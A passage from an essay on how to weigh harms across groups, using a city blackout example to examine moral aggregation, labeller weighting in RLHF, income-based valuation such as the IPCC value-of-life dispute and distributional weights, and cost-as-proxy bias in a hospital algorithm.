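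He gives a test for seriousness in a later paper, *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2017). A person's claim counts if we could sympathise with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with someone who would let a stranger die rather than spend the rest of her life in bed, but much less easily with someone who would do so to avoid a headache.

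In the city, the answer therefore depends on whether a loss of 1 unit is comparable with a loss of 4. If it is, Q's claims count, and the city cuts off P because P's losses total 4,000 and Q's total 5,000. If it isn't, only P's claims count, and the city cuts off Q. Losses that differ by a factor of four seem close enough to add together, and losses that differ by a factor of a thousand do not, but it is hard to say where between them the line should fall.

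Wherever the threshold is set, a small change in harm can reverse the result. Suppose harms count when they are at least a fifth as large as the strongest competing harm. With 4 units at stake for each resident of P, Q's claims count and P loses power. Then one resident of P starts using a breathing machine at home and would lose 6 units instead of 4. P's total rises only from 4,000 to 4,002, but the strongest claim in P is now 6, so Q's claims no longer count and its 5,000 people lose power instead. Voorhoeve might accept this, since part of his case for the principle is respect for the person with most at stake. A sensible city would buy the resident a battery. But if it applied the principle as a formula, each district would have a strong incentive to find one severe case.

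Parfit offers a different explanation of why one large harm seems to outweigh many small ones. He suspects that people are really concerned for whoever would end up worst off. To separate this from concern about the size of each loss, he asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind or save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. The single person faces the greater loss, but whoever we fail to help ends up both blind and arthritic. If that makes us willing to help the many, then we care about how badly off people end up, and not only how much they lose.

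If everyone in the city starts out equally well off, concern for the worst-off person favours sparing P, because a blackout would leave P's residents worse off than Q's. If Q's residents were already much poorer, the same concern could favour sparing Q. A system that compares only the losses from tonight's blackout can't tell these cases apart.

### Counting size twice

In a weighted sum, a group's size already enters through *n*, the number of people in it. Some rules also give members of a large group a higher harm weight, and then size counts twice. If each weight *w* is proportional to the group's size, the group's score becomes proportional to

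$$n_g \times n_g \times h_g = n_g^2 \, h_g$$

Q has five times as many residents as P and a weight of 5 to P's 1, so the same harm per person scores 25 times as high in Q. Cutting off Q scores 25,000. The system would cut off P unless a blackout there caused more than 25 units of harm per resident. Under equal weights, the threshold would be 5 units.

The extra weight also depends on where the city draws its district boundaries. If it divides Q into five neighbourhoods of 1,000 people, each has the same weight as P, and cutting off all five scores 5,000 again, even though the same people suffer the same blackout. Weighting each person equally gives the same total however the city draws its districts.

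Both sides in the debate about numbers can agree that the size of a group doesn't change how much each member's loss matters. Taurek points out that a person's death is no greater a loss to that person because four others also die. Those who want to add up the five deaths can accept this, since they reach a larger total by counting five losses, without treating any one of them as larger. Having more neighbours is as poor a reason as income to count a resident of Q five times as much as a resident of P.

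A blackout over a wide area sometimes hurts each person more, because the nearest open pharmacy may be further away and fewer people have a friend with a working heater. These effects belong in *h*, the harm per person, where engineers can measure them. Raising *w* for the same reason would count them twice. A scoring sheet can also double count by awarding points for total expected harm and then more points for the number of people affected.

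The opposite mistake is to give every district the same total weight. Each resident of P would then count five times as much as a resident of Q, and large districts would gain weight by splitting up on paper.

### How RLHF works

A chatbot's developer rarely writes down harms and weights for each group. People's choices shape the system instead, and numbers enter through how many choices each group supplies. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, set out the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in three steps:

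1. Developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on good examples of the task.
2. This model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score *r*.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had after step 1.

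The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between scores into a probability. The chance that a labeller prefers answer *y* to answer *y′* is

$$P(y \text{ over } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The third step then maximises the average of

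$$r - \beta \times D$$

where *D* measures how far the model has drifted and β sets the size of the penalty.

In the standard version, the developers fit one reward model to all the choices without considering who made them. Each choice adds one term to the calculation in step 2, so a group that supplies more choices adds more terms.

### A lottery among labellers

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved how this pooling affects people's expected welfare under two main assumptions (Proposition 4). Each person's utility must be a weighted sum of a fixed list of features of the answers, such as length or politeness, and the mix of questions in training must match the mix in use. Each person's expected welfare under the trained model is then the same as it would be if, for each question, one of the people who labelled it were drawn at random and the model gave the answer that person would choose.

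The proof depends on how the fitting in step 2 ends. The calculation stops when no small change to the scores would improve the fit. At that point, the model's choices match the labellers' choices on average, once each choice is multiplied by the difference in features between the two answers. These averages form the model's impact,

$$\psi = \text{average over questions } z \text{ of } \left(\mu_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \alpha_z$$

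where μ is the share of labels that went to the first answer and α is the difference in features. A person's welfare is this impact multiplied, feature by feature, by how much the person cares about each one. Two procedures with the same impact are therefore equally good for everybody. The match is an average over questions, and the model need not imitate the labellers on each one.

Suppose five-sixths of the labellers come from Q, and they are asked only which district should lose power. If everyone favours their own district, five-sixths of the labels will be for cutting off P, and the trained model will recommend cutting off P five times out of six. With P's harm at 4 units, the expected total is about 4,167 units, slightly more than the 4,000 that would result from adding up harms with equal weights and choosing the smaller total. With P's harm at 6, the model still recommends cutting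 off P just as often, so it does no better than the lottery among residents.

A group's influence depends on its share of the labels, which can differ from its share of the population or of the labellers. If the developer hired half its labellers from each district, the model would recommend cutting off P half the time, even though P has a sixth of the people. If Q's labellers worked twice as fast, they would have twice the influence. The shares can also vary between questions, so a group might have many labellers in total but very few on the question that matters most to it.

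The lottery result describes a model that picks each answer with the probability the reward model implies. A model that always picks the highest-scoring answer behaves differently. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two groups of nearly equal size that prefer opposite answers. With no penalty for drifting from the original model, RLHF gives the slightly more popular answer every time. Under these conditions, RLHF is equivalent to the Borda rule, a voting method that gives an answer one point each time a person ranks it above a rival.

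The size of β determines where a model lies between these two cases. In the city, the five-to-one split in the labels puts cutting off P about 1.6 points ahead. If the model after step 1 was equally likely to give either answer, a β of 1 produces odds of five to one, the same as in the labels. A β of 0.5 raises the odds to 25 to one, and a β of 0.1 raises them to nearly ten million to one. So a setting that engineers may think of as technical can make the model give the answer favored by five-sixths of the labels almost every time.

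### What a label leaves out

Like a vote, a label records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. A large set of labels still carries some information about strength, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose less consistently when little is at stake. Suppose 1 unit of harm corresponds to one point of reward. A labeller from Q facing a loss of 1 unit then votes to cut off P only 73 percent of the time, while a labeller from P facing a loss of 6 units votes the other way 99.8 percent of the time. If five-sixths of the labellers are from Q, about 61 percent of labels favour cutting off P, compared with 83 percent if everyone always voted for their own group. Nearly all of this drop comes from Q's labellers being inconsistent. Raising P's harm to 600 units would only move P's labellers from 99.8 percent to almost 100, and the overall share would still be about 61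 percent.

How much this matters depends on what people disagree about. In the data that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined, people judging kidney allocation and food donations mostly differed in how strongly they held their preferences. In the data on chatbot answers and trolley problems, they disagreed about which option was better. Pooled RLHF left some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data worse off than a model that chose between the two answers at random. Adding up everyone's welfare also left some people worse off than random choice, so knowing more about how strongly people hold their preferences would not by itself protect everyone.

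### Learning what a small group wants

One response is to remove group size from the objective. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group's score is lowest. This applies Rawls's maximin principle to groups of labellers. The method needs a way to compare scores between groups, which the Bradley–Terry model alone can't provide, because adding ten points to every score in one group's reward model wouldn't change the choices that model predicts.

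Group size also affects how much data developers have about what a group wants. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the guaranteed accuracy of a group's reward model depends on how many choices the group has supplied. The margin of error shrinks roughly with the square root of that number, so a group with a hundredth as much data has a margin about ten times as wide. Even developers who are fully committed to helping that group may not know what it wants.

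Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, uses everyone's choices to learn which traits people care about, then uses each group's own choices to estimate how much that group cares about each trait. They compared the two methods on a film-review task and school mathematics problems, using formulas to simulate a majority and a minority. On film reviews, the majority wanted short answers, while the minority wanted positive ones and, to a lesser extent, short ones. On the mathematics problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted step-by-step explanation. The table shows how well the answers satisfied the minority; higher scores are better.

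| Minority's share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On film reviews, the minority's score fell under both methods as its share shrank, but it fell less under SharedRep. A model trained on the groups' true preferences scored 0.808, well above what either method achieved for the minority. On mathematics, SharedRep scored higher than MaxMin at minority shares up to 10 percent and lower at 15 and 20 percent. Perhaps using the majority's data helps a group with few labels but hurts it once it has enough of its own. However, MaxMin's mathematics score was lower at 5 percent than at 1 percent, which sample size can't explain,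 so these figures are a poor basis for setting an exact threshold. The simulated groups were built to share a trait, and real groups may have less in common.

In the weighted sum, these methods address an error in *h*. A city could give P's residents full weight and still underestimate their losses because few of them answered its survey. Collecting more answers from P would correct the estimate without giving P extra weight. In pooled RLHF, correcting the estimate is hard to separate from adding weight, because extra labels from P also count as extra votes.

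Groups can fare unequally even when they are the same size. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters. One group liked concise answers, another liked detailed ones and the third liked technical, formal ones. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. A single reward model trained on the pooled choices predicted only 46.9 percent of preferences correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 40.3 percent for one group to 56.2 percent for another.

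The researchers then sorted the raters into three clusters by the answers they had preferred and trained a separate reward model for each cluster. Accuracy rose to 67.9 percent, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Each group had a third of the raters, although the researchers describe the problem as a majority dominating minorities and label the groups accordingly. The experiment therefore tests the effect of averaging incompatible tastes in one model and can't show the effect of head count. The researchers held back only 15 simulated raters, a quarter of the total, for testing, and they scored existing answers without training a chatbot.

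### Influence in proportion to numbers

Another possible aim is to give each group influence that matches its share of the population. Kim and colleagues state this as an axiom called population-proportional alignment. Let *s* be the share of people whose first choice is a given answer, and let π be the probability that the system gives that answer. The axiom requires

$$\frac{\pi}{s} \geq \alpha$$

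for every answer that is someone's first choice, where α is a positive number no greater than 1. If α is 1, an answer that a sixth of people like best appears at least a sixth of the time. Lower values allow the system to fall short of this by a limited factor.

Their other new axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. However the group misreports, the probability of its favourite answer must stay below a limit that rises linearly with the group's true share of the population, *s*, and reaches 1 only when the group is the whole population. For the method that Kim and colleagues propose, the general limit is (*s* + 1)/2, so a group with a sixth of the population could never push its favourite above about 58 percent. When there are only two answers, their more exact limit is the group's own share, one sixth.

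The method scores each answer by its worst result in a head-to-head vote, then assigns probabilities in proportion to these scores. With only X (cutting off P) and Y (cutting off Q) on the ballot, X gets five-sixths and Y gets one-sixth, matching the districts' shares of the population. If a third option, Z, has the districts take turns, everyone ranks it second, behind sparing their own district altogether. X wins both its contests with five-sixths of the vote, while Y and Z each have a worst result of one-sixth, so X gets a probability of five-sevenths and Y and Z get one-seventh each. Z, the compromise everyone could accept, does no better than Y, which five-sixths of residents rank last, because the axiom depends only on people's first choices.

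Perfect proportionality is often impossible because different populations can produce the same results in head-to-head votes. With *M* possible answers, no method that relies on such votes can guarantee every group more than 2/*M* of its share in all cases. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, Kim and colleagues' method did much better than that, giving every group at least 49 percent of its proportional share, whereas RLHF gave at least one group nothing. The tradeoff was that their method's recommendation beat a randomly chosen film in only 60 percent of comparisons, against 78 percent for RLHF. The gains were less consistent when they trained a language model. Compared with a common simplified form of RLHF, the guaranteed fraction rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for groups that differed over style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for groups that differed over the level of expertise they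 wanted.

Proportional influence seems a reasonable target when people disagree about taste. When some users like short answers and others like long ones, nobody loses much if the model sometimes gives the length others prefer.

Proportional influence is a poor way to decide who bears a serious harm. Suppose each blackout in the sixty shortages does 1 unit of harm to every affected resident. Under proportional influence, P loses power fifty times and Q ten times. P, the smaller district, gets its way in proportion to its size, but each of its residents goes through five times as many blackouts as each resident of Q. A coin toss for each shortage would give each district about thirty blackouts. It would also do more harm in total, about 180,000 units, compared with 100,000 under proportional influence and 60,000 if P went dark every time. Proportional influence is therefore a compromise between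 the smallest total and an equal burden, and the sizes of the districts determine that compromise without anyone having decided that it is the right one.

The split also ignores severity. If each blackout in P did its residents 600 units of harm, P would still lose power fifty times out of sixty. Muñoz mentions the similar complaint that majority rule gives no priority to people with more at stake, and he doubts that this amounts to treating them unequally. He may be right about people as voters, but equal consideration applies to harms, and a rule that gives a loss of 600 units the same influence as a loss of 1 unit does not give equal harms equal weight.

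A developer could use proportional shares for questions of taste and add up harms for everything else. But the labels alone don't distinguish the two kinds of question, because a labeller rejects a long-winded answer with the same click as a dangerous one. The developer would have to ask labellers how much each answer matters to them, and they would then have a reason to exaggerate.

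## Income and cost as measures of harm

Economists often measure a harm by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to avoid it, because people have less reason to exaggerate a harm if doing so means paying more. But what people would pay depends on how much money they have as well as on how badly the harm would hurt them.

Suppose residents of Q earn twice as much as residents of P, and everyone would pay the same share of their income to avoid the same harm. A resident of Q would pay $100 to avoid 1 unit of harm, and a resident of P would pay $50. Cutting off P does 6 units of harm to each of its 1,000 residents, or 6,000 units in total, which they would pay $300,000 to avoid. Cutting off Q does 1 unit to each of 5,000 residents, or 5,000 units in total, which they would pay $500,000 to avoid. Comparing the dollar totals moves the blackout to P, where it does more harm,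 because each unit of harm to P's residents counts half as much as a unit to Q's. This can happen without anyone at the utility deciding that richer people matter more, because an engineer only has to look up what customers would pay.

Income can also affect a measure that doesn't include it. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on appraising public projects, describes how analysts can value green space by the amount it adds to nearby house prices. If a park adds 5 percent, its measured value is £20,000 for the owner of a £400,000 house and £10,000 for the owner of a £200,000 house, even if both families use it equally.

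### The Kaldor–Hicks test

The usual justification for adding up these sums is a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. The people who gain don't have to actually pay the compensation.

Moving the blackout from Q to P passes the test because it saves Q's residents $500,000 and costs P's residents $300,000. Each resident of Q could pay $60, enough to give each resident of P $300, and still be $40 better off. P's residents would then have little to complain about. But the move passes even if Q's residents pay nothing and P's residents spend the evening in the dark without compensation.

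The result also depends on how we measure compensation. Willingness to accept is the smallest payment someone would take to put up with a harm. Unlike willingness to pay, it isn't limited by the person's income. A resident of P who could pay at most $300 to avoid the blackout might want $1,000 to agree to it. If every resident wanted that much, compensation would cost $1 million and the change would fail the test. So the result can depend on whether P's residents have a right to electricity that others must pay them to give up, or must themselves pay to avoid the blackout.

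### The value of a statistical life

The same method puts a price on the risk of death. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, gives an example in *The Use of Average Damages*, part of its 2001 report. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average, so $1 million is their value of a statistical life. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes the same calculation for one person, which is to divide the payment by the change in risk:

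$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\$10}{1/100{,}000} = \$1{,}000{,}000$$

The figure summarises what people would pay for small changes in risk. It isn't a price at which anyone would agree to die.

Since richer people would pay more for the same reduction in risk, an agency could assign a higher value to reducing their risk. Agencies usually apply one average value to everyone instead. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, adopted one central figure in 1999. The agency's *Value of Statistical Life Analysis and Environmental Policy* (2004) reported that most of its main analyses since then had used that figure, adjusted for inflation. One practical reason for using an average is that a clean-air rule affects everyone who breathes the air. There is also a moral reason, as the IPCC notes that many analysts find it unacceptable to use different values for a policy that countries decide on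 together. It also concedes that the average isn't what individuals would actually pay.

Using one average value for everyone can hurt poor people when they have to pay for their own protection. Suppose the average person would pay $10 for a small reduction in risk, a poor resident would pay $5, and a new safety rule adds $8 to everyone's water bill. The rule passes a cost-benefit test that uses the average value, but the poor resident would rather have kept the $8. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this kind of argument in 2004 to defend values that vary between people. The argument holds only when the people protected also bear the cost. If the city as a whole pays, a lower value for poor residents just gets them less protection.

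### The dispute over the IPCC's 1995 report

In 1995, economists writing a chapter of the IPCC's second report assigned different values to lives in different countries. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that they valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones. Lean (1995), in *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World*, gave the figures in pounds: £940,000 for a life in Europe or North America, £180,000 in the former Soviet Union and £62,500 in developing countries, where most of the deaths would occur. The economists conceded in their draft that the calculations "reflect discrimination against the less well off".

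The report estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would do damage worth 1.5 to 2 percent of the world's output. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a British pressure group, pointed out that preventing the doubling was expected to cost more than 2 percent. Governments could therefore have read the report as advice to do very little.

India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had already written to other ministers calling the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the summary of the group's work. They wanted every life to be valued equally, preferably at the higher figure.

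One of the economists, David Pearce of University College London, told the journalist that the team would not revise the chapter or apologise for it. He accepted that a common value might be legitimate but said that the IPCC hadn't asked for one. He also said that averaging the values would barely change the overall result, and that there was no scientific basis for valuing every life at the higher figure.

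To check his claim about averaging, suppose warming kills nine people in poor countries for every one in rich countries.

| Value of each life | Total damage from ten deaths | Poor countries' share |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million (rich), $100,000 (poor) | $2.4 million | 37.5% |
| $240,000 for everyone (the average over the ten deaths) | $2.4 million | 90% |
| $1.5 million for everyone | $15 million | 90% |

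As he said, averaging leaves the total unchanged, but it changes who appears to suffer most of the damage, which matters when countries argue about who should pay to prevent it. The IPCC said in the final *Summary for Policymakers* that a global average could greatly increase the developing world's share of the damage without changing the total, and that using the rich countries' value for everyone would raise the total several times over.

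He was also right that science can't show that every life is worth $1.5 million, but it can't show that a life in India is worth $100,000 either. Surveys and wages can show what people would pay to avoid a risk. The economists also made an ethical choice when they treated that sum as a measure of how bad those people's deaths are.

Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, argued that willingness to pay was the wrong measure. It suits benefits that people might buy, whereas climate change is a harm, caused mostly by past and present consumption in rich countries. The right measure would then be the compensation victims would accept, which poverty doesn't limit in the same way. They valued every life at $1.5 million. They also objected that the economists had assumed the income gap between rich and poor countries would be as wide in 2050 as in 1988.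 If poor countries grew richer, willingness to pay would rise there too.

Meyer and Cooper put the damage in 2050 at between 12 and 130 percent of the world's output. The value they gave to lives explains only part of the difference between their estimate and the official one. They also revalued other losses (the original figures priced a hectare of wetland in China at a tenth of one in a rich country), allowed for more warming, and included deaths from malaria and malnutrition. A range that wide is weak evidence for any particular total. But their argument about compensation doesn't depend on the estimate, and it seems to me the strongest one the critics had.

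The governments agreed to say in the IPCC's final summary that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. Two years later, three economists who had worked on the disputed chapter proposed a way to correct the totals.

### Weighting money by income

Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1997), in *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages*, kept willingness to pay as the raw measure but multiplied each group's figure by a weight before adding. Such a distributional weight allows for the greater value of a dollar to a poorer person. The usual formula is

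$$w = \left(\frac{y_{\text{ref}}}{y}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

where *y* is the group's income, *y*<sub>ref</sub> is a reference income such as the national median, and the power ε (epsilon) describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A power of 0 treats every dollar alike. With a power of 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income.

In the city, we can take Q's income as the reference, so Q's weight is 1 and its harm stays at 5,000.

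| Power | Weight on P's money | P's harm after weighting | District cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | P |
| 1 | 2 | 6,000 | Q |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | about 7,400 | Q |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | about 7,900 | Q |

Any power above about 0.74 moves the blackout back to Q. A power of 1 restores the original 6,000 units exactly, because we assumed that willingness to pay is proportional to income. A power of 1.4 gives more than 6,000. If money lost its value that quickly, P's residents would have offered only about 38 percent of what Q's would pay to avoid the same harm, and the weight would have brought the total back to 6,000. They offered 50 percent, so either the blackout hurts them more than we thought or 1.4 is too high. We can't tell which from the prices alone.

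The same reasoning explains the use of one average value of life. If willingness to pay is proportional to income, weighting it by the inverse of income (a power of 1) gives every life the same value. The IPCC notes that using averages amounts to choosing that power. Fankhauser and colleagues found that valuing lives equally is compatible with many, but not all, reasonable views of welfare.

An analyst who starts with an average has therefore already made the correction. Applying a weight of 2.64 again would count a life in P as 2.64 times a life in Q. A prioritarian might want to give the worse off some extra weight, but should argue for it openly rather than introduce it by mistakenly correcting twice.

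When analysts avoid that error, distributional weights are consistent with equal consideration. The weights convert dollar amounts back into something closer to harm, so a city that could measure harm directly wouldn't need them.

### What official guidance now recommends

The United States briefly adopted such weights. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, added the formula to Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing new rules. It used median US income as the reference and a power of 1.4, and included the same weights in Circular A-94, which covers federal programs. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the office had published a draft that April and kept the recommendation on weights after public comment. The economist Blomquist, one of the draft's peer reviewers, had argued in *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of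 Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis* that the main estimates should use conventional market values, with effects on particular groups shown as a complement.

The Trump administration withdrew the weights in 2025. In an executive order of January 31, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), President Trump told the budget director to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. Under the 2003 version, agencies describe who gains and who loses separately from the main total. On April 8 the director, Russell Vought, also restored the 1992 text of Circular A-94 in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

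The UK has kept its weights. The current Green Book, updated in February 2026, has the same formula with a power of 1.3. Analysts first adjust income for household size. They may then apply the weights, but they must also show the unweighted figures so that a minister can see how much the weighting changes the result.

The British formula uses the national median as its reference income, but the choice of reference does not affect a comparison between two districts. If the median is £30,000, P's residents have £20,000 and Q's have £40,000, the weights are about 1.69 and 0.69, so a pound for P's residents still counts 2.46 times as much as a pound for Q's. The reference matters when analysts compare a weighted benefit with an unweighted cost, such as spending from general taxation.

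Weights also have to reflect who ultimately gains. If a faster train to a poor district raises rents there, some of the poor passengers' gain goes to landlords. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), a study by the consultancy Systra and the Institute for Transport Studies, covers this kind of pass-through.

The Green Book also offers a unit that avoids the problem for some harms. Analysts can estimate how much a policy changes people's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and put one price on a one-point change lasting a year, so that a point counts the same for a rich person and a poor one. This assumes that people use the scale in similar ways, which raises the old difficulty of comparing welfare between people.

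### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Many economists would still count a dollar equally no matter who gains or loses it. In *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) argue that a government should choose the programs with the largest total gains and use taxes to distribute those gains.

The city example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose the city cuts off P, collects $80 from each resident of Q and gives each resident of P $400. Losing power would have cost each resident of Q $100, so they are each $20 better off. Each resident of P receives $400 for a harm they price at $300. Residents of both districts therefore prefer this to a blackout in Q. Yet distributional weights and equal harm weights would both have cut off Q. Anyone who cares about the poor should prefer the blackout in P, provided that P's residents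 receive the payment.

*Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) answers the objection that taxes discourage work. A rule that favours people with low incomes also discourages work, because they lose its protection when they earn more. If the rule transfers as much to the poor as a tax would, it discourages work about as much, and it also distorts whatever it was meant to govern. In the city, that distortion is the $200,000 lost by putting the blackout where it does more financial damage.

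That second cost is large when incomes differ widely. If one group has four times the median income and another has a quarter of it, a power of 1.4 makes a dollar count about 48 times as much for the poorer group. A weighted analysis would then approve a rule that took $47 from the richer group to give the poorer one $1, although a tax could deliver far more of that $47.

The weak point is that the winners may never compensate the losers. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has argued that the mere possibility of compensation gives the losers no reason to accept a policy. *Is Efficiency Biased?* (Liscow, 2018) argues that choosing policies by willingness to pay systematically favours the rich unless taxes adjust to make up for it, and that in practice they often don't. Officials who decide on a blackout or a rail route usually have no power over taxes, and legislators, who do, rarely revisit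 taxes after each decision.

Gains and losses may even out over many decisions, as defenders sometimes argue, if different people lose each time. They don't even out when the measure causes the same people to lose repeatedly, because a system that prices P's harm at half will keep rating P as the cheaper district to cut off.

An income tax is also a blunt way to compensate P, because it treats a poor household there like an equally poor household in a district that kept its power. A credit on the electricity bill would reach the households that lost power. Between countries, there is no such tax. In its 1995 summary, the IPCC accepted that analysts may separate efficiency from fairness, but said this is valid for policy only if institutions that can redistribute the costs exist or can be created. No such institution accompanied the lower value for a life in India.

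The two positions are closer than they seem, because unweighted monetary cost is a good guide to harm when the people who lose are actually compensated, and the case for weighting costs by income is strongest when they won't be. A utility could reasonably let software choose where to cut power based on cost if the software also credited the bills of the customers it cut off.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

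In all these cases, somebody chose to measure harm in money. A machine-learning system can also end up measuring harm in money because of what its developers train it to predict. The best-known example is a program that US hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of that patient's care in the next. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with the top 3 percent of scores for a program with extra nurses and appointments, and it asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year.

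The developers had left race out of the data. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients and found that the program predicted costs about equally well for both. But at the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The hospital had been spending about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and differences in how doctors treated them. The program correctly predicted that these patients would cost less, and the hospital treated lower predicted costs as a sign of lower need.

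In the weighted sum, the error is in *h*, the measured harm. Assuming all chronic conditions are equally serious, the system counted a condition in a Black patient near the cutoff as about 79 percent of one in a white patient. The true figure may have been lower, because people who see doctors less often have more undiagnosed conditions.

The researchers estimated that closing the gap in health at each score would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained new versions of the program on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

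The program's developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the developer tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. In October 2019 New York's health and insurance regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which owned the developer, and told it to stop using the program or show that it did not discriminate.

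Cost is the right target for an insurer that wants to predict next year's bills. The mistake was to use predicted cost to decide who needed help. Ordinary accuracy tests couldn't reveal this mistake because they compared the predictions with actual spending, which was itself unequal.

### Relief money in proportion to revenue

A much simpler formula had a similar effect in 2020. Congress had set aside $175 billion to help hospitals and other health providers through the Covid-19 pandemic, and the Department of Health and Human Services had to get it out quickly. It divided the first $50 billion of general funding in proportion to each provider's patient revenue in 2018:

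$$\text{grant} = \$50 \text{ billion} \times \frac{\text{provider's revenue}}{\$2.5 \text{ trillion}}$$

Each provider got about 2 percent of its earlier revenue. A hospital that had taken in $200 million received $4 million, and one that had taken in $100 million received $2 million, even if both had the same number of beds and Covid patients. Private insurers pay more than public programs for the same treatment, so the formula favoured hospitals with more privately insured patients. KFF, a health policy organisation, estimated in May 2020 that the 10 percent of hospitals with the largest share of revenue from private insurance got $44,321 per bed, while the 10 percent with the smallest share got $20,710.

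*Allocation of COVID-19 Relief Funding to Disproportionately Black Counties* (Kakani, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) found that, among counties that had received similar amounts of relief funding, those with a disproportionately large Black population had more Covid cases, more chronic illness and hospitals in worse financial health.

The department had a reasonable case for using revenue. It already had the figures, and Congress meant the money to cover lost income as well as the cost of treating Covid. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and those that normally earned the most from them probably lost the most. Revenue was a fair measure of that loss, but it didn't show how many sick people a hospital had to treat. The department later made separate payments to hospitals with many Covid patients and to hospitals serving many poor patients, including $10 billion for the latter in June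 2020.

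## Economic contribution as a ground for priority

The relief formula paid hospitals according to what they had already earned. People sometimes make a similar argument that patients who contribute more to the economy should be treated first. Economic contribution here means what a person or group adds to output, tax revenue or other people's welfare.

The argument for giving productive people priority can rest on either the intrinsic claim that their suffering matters more in itself or the indirect claim that sparing them also spares the people who rely on their work. *Ethical analysis examining the prioritisation of living donor transplantation* makes a similar distinction between the intrinsic value of health, which applies to everyone, and the additional instrumental value of a living organ donor, who can save someone else.

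The intrinsic claim conflicts with equal consideration because, as in Singer's argument about IQ, a банker's broken leg hurts no more than a cleaner's. The indirect claim is compatible with equal consideration because the extra weight comes from the interests of the other people who get help.

### The nurse and her ten patients

Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two equally ill patients, each of whom would lose 100 units of welfare without it. One is a nurse who, if she recovers, will return to work in time to treat ten more people, each of whom would otherwise lose 20 units. Turning her away does 300 units of harm (100 to her and 200 to her future patients), while turning the other patient away does 100. The nurse gets the bed even though all twelve people have a harm weight of 1.

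The hospital could reach the same decision by giving the nurse a harm weight of 3 and ignoring the ten patients. But suppose she needs three months to recover and the emergency will be over by then. Her recovery would not help the ten, so she and the other patient would have equal claims. A weight of 3 would still give her priority, and it would also give her priority for a hearing aid after she retired.

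We can write the expected benefit to other people as

$$B = r \times s \times n \times h$$

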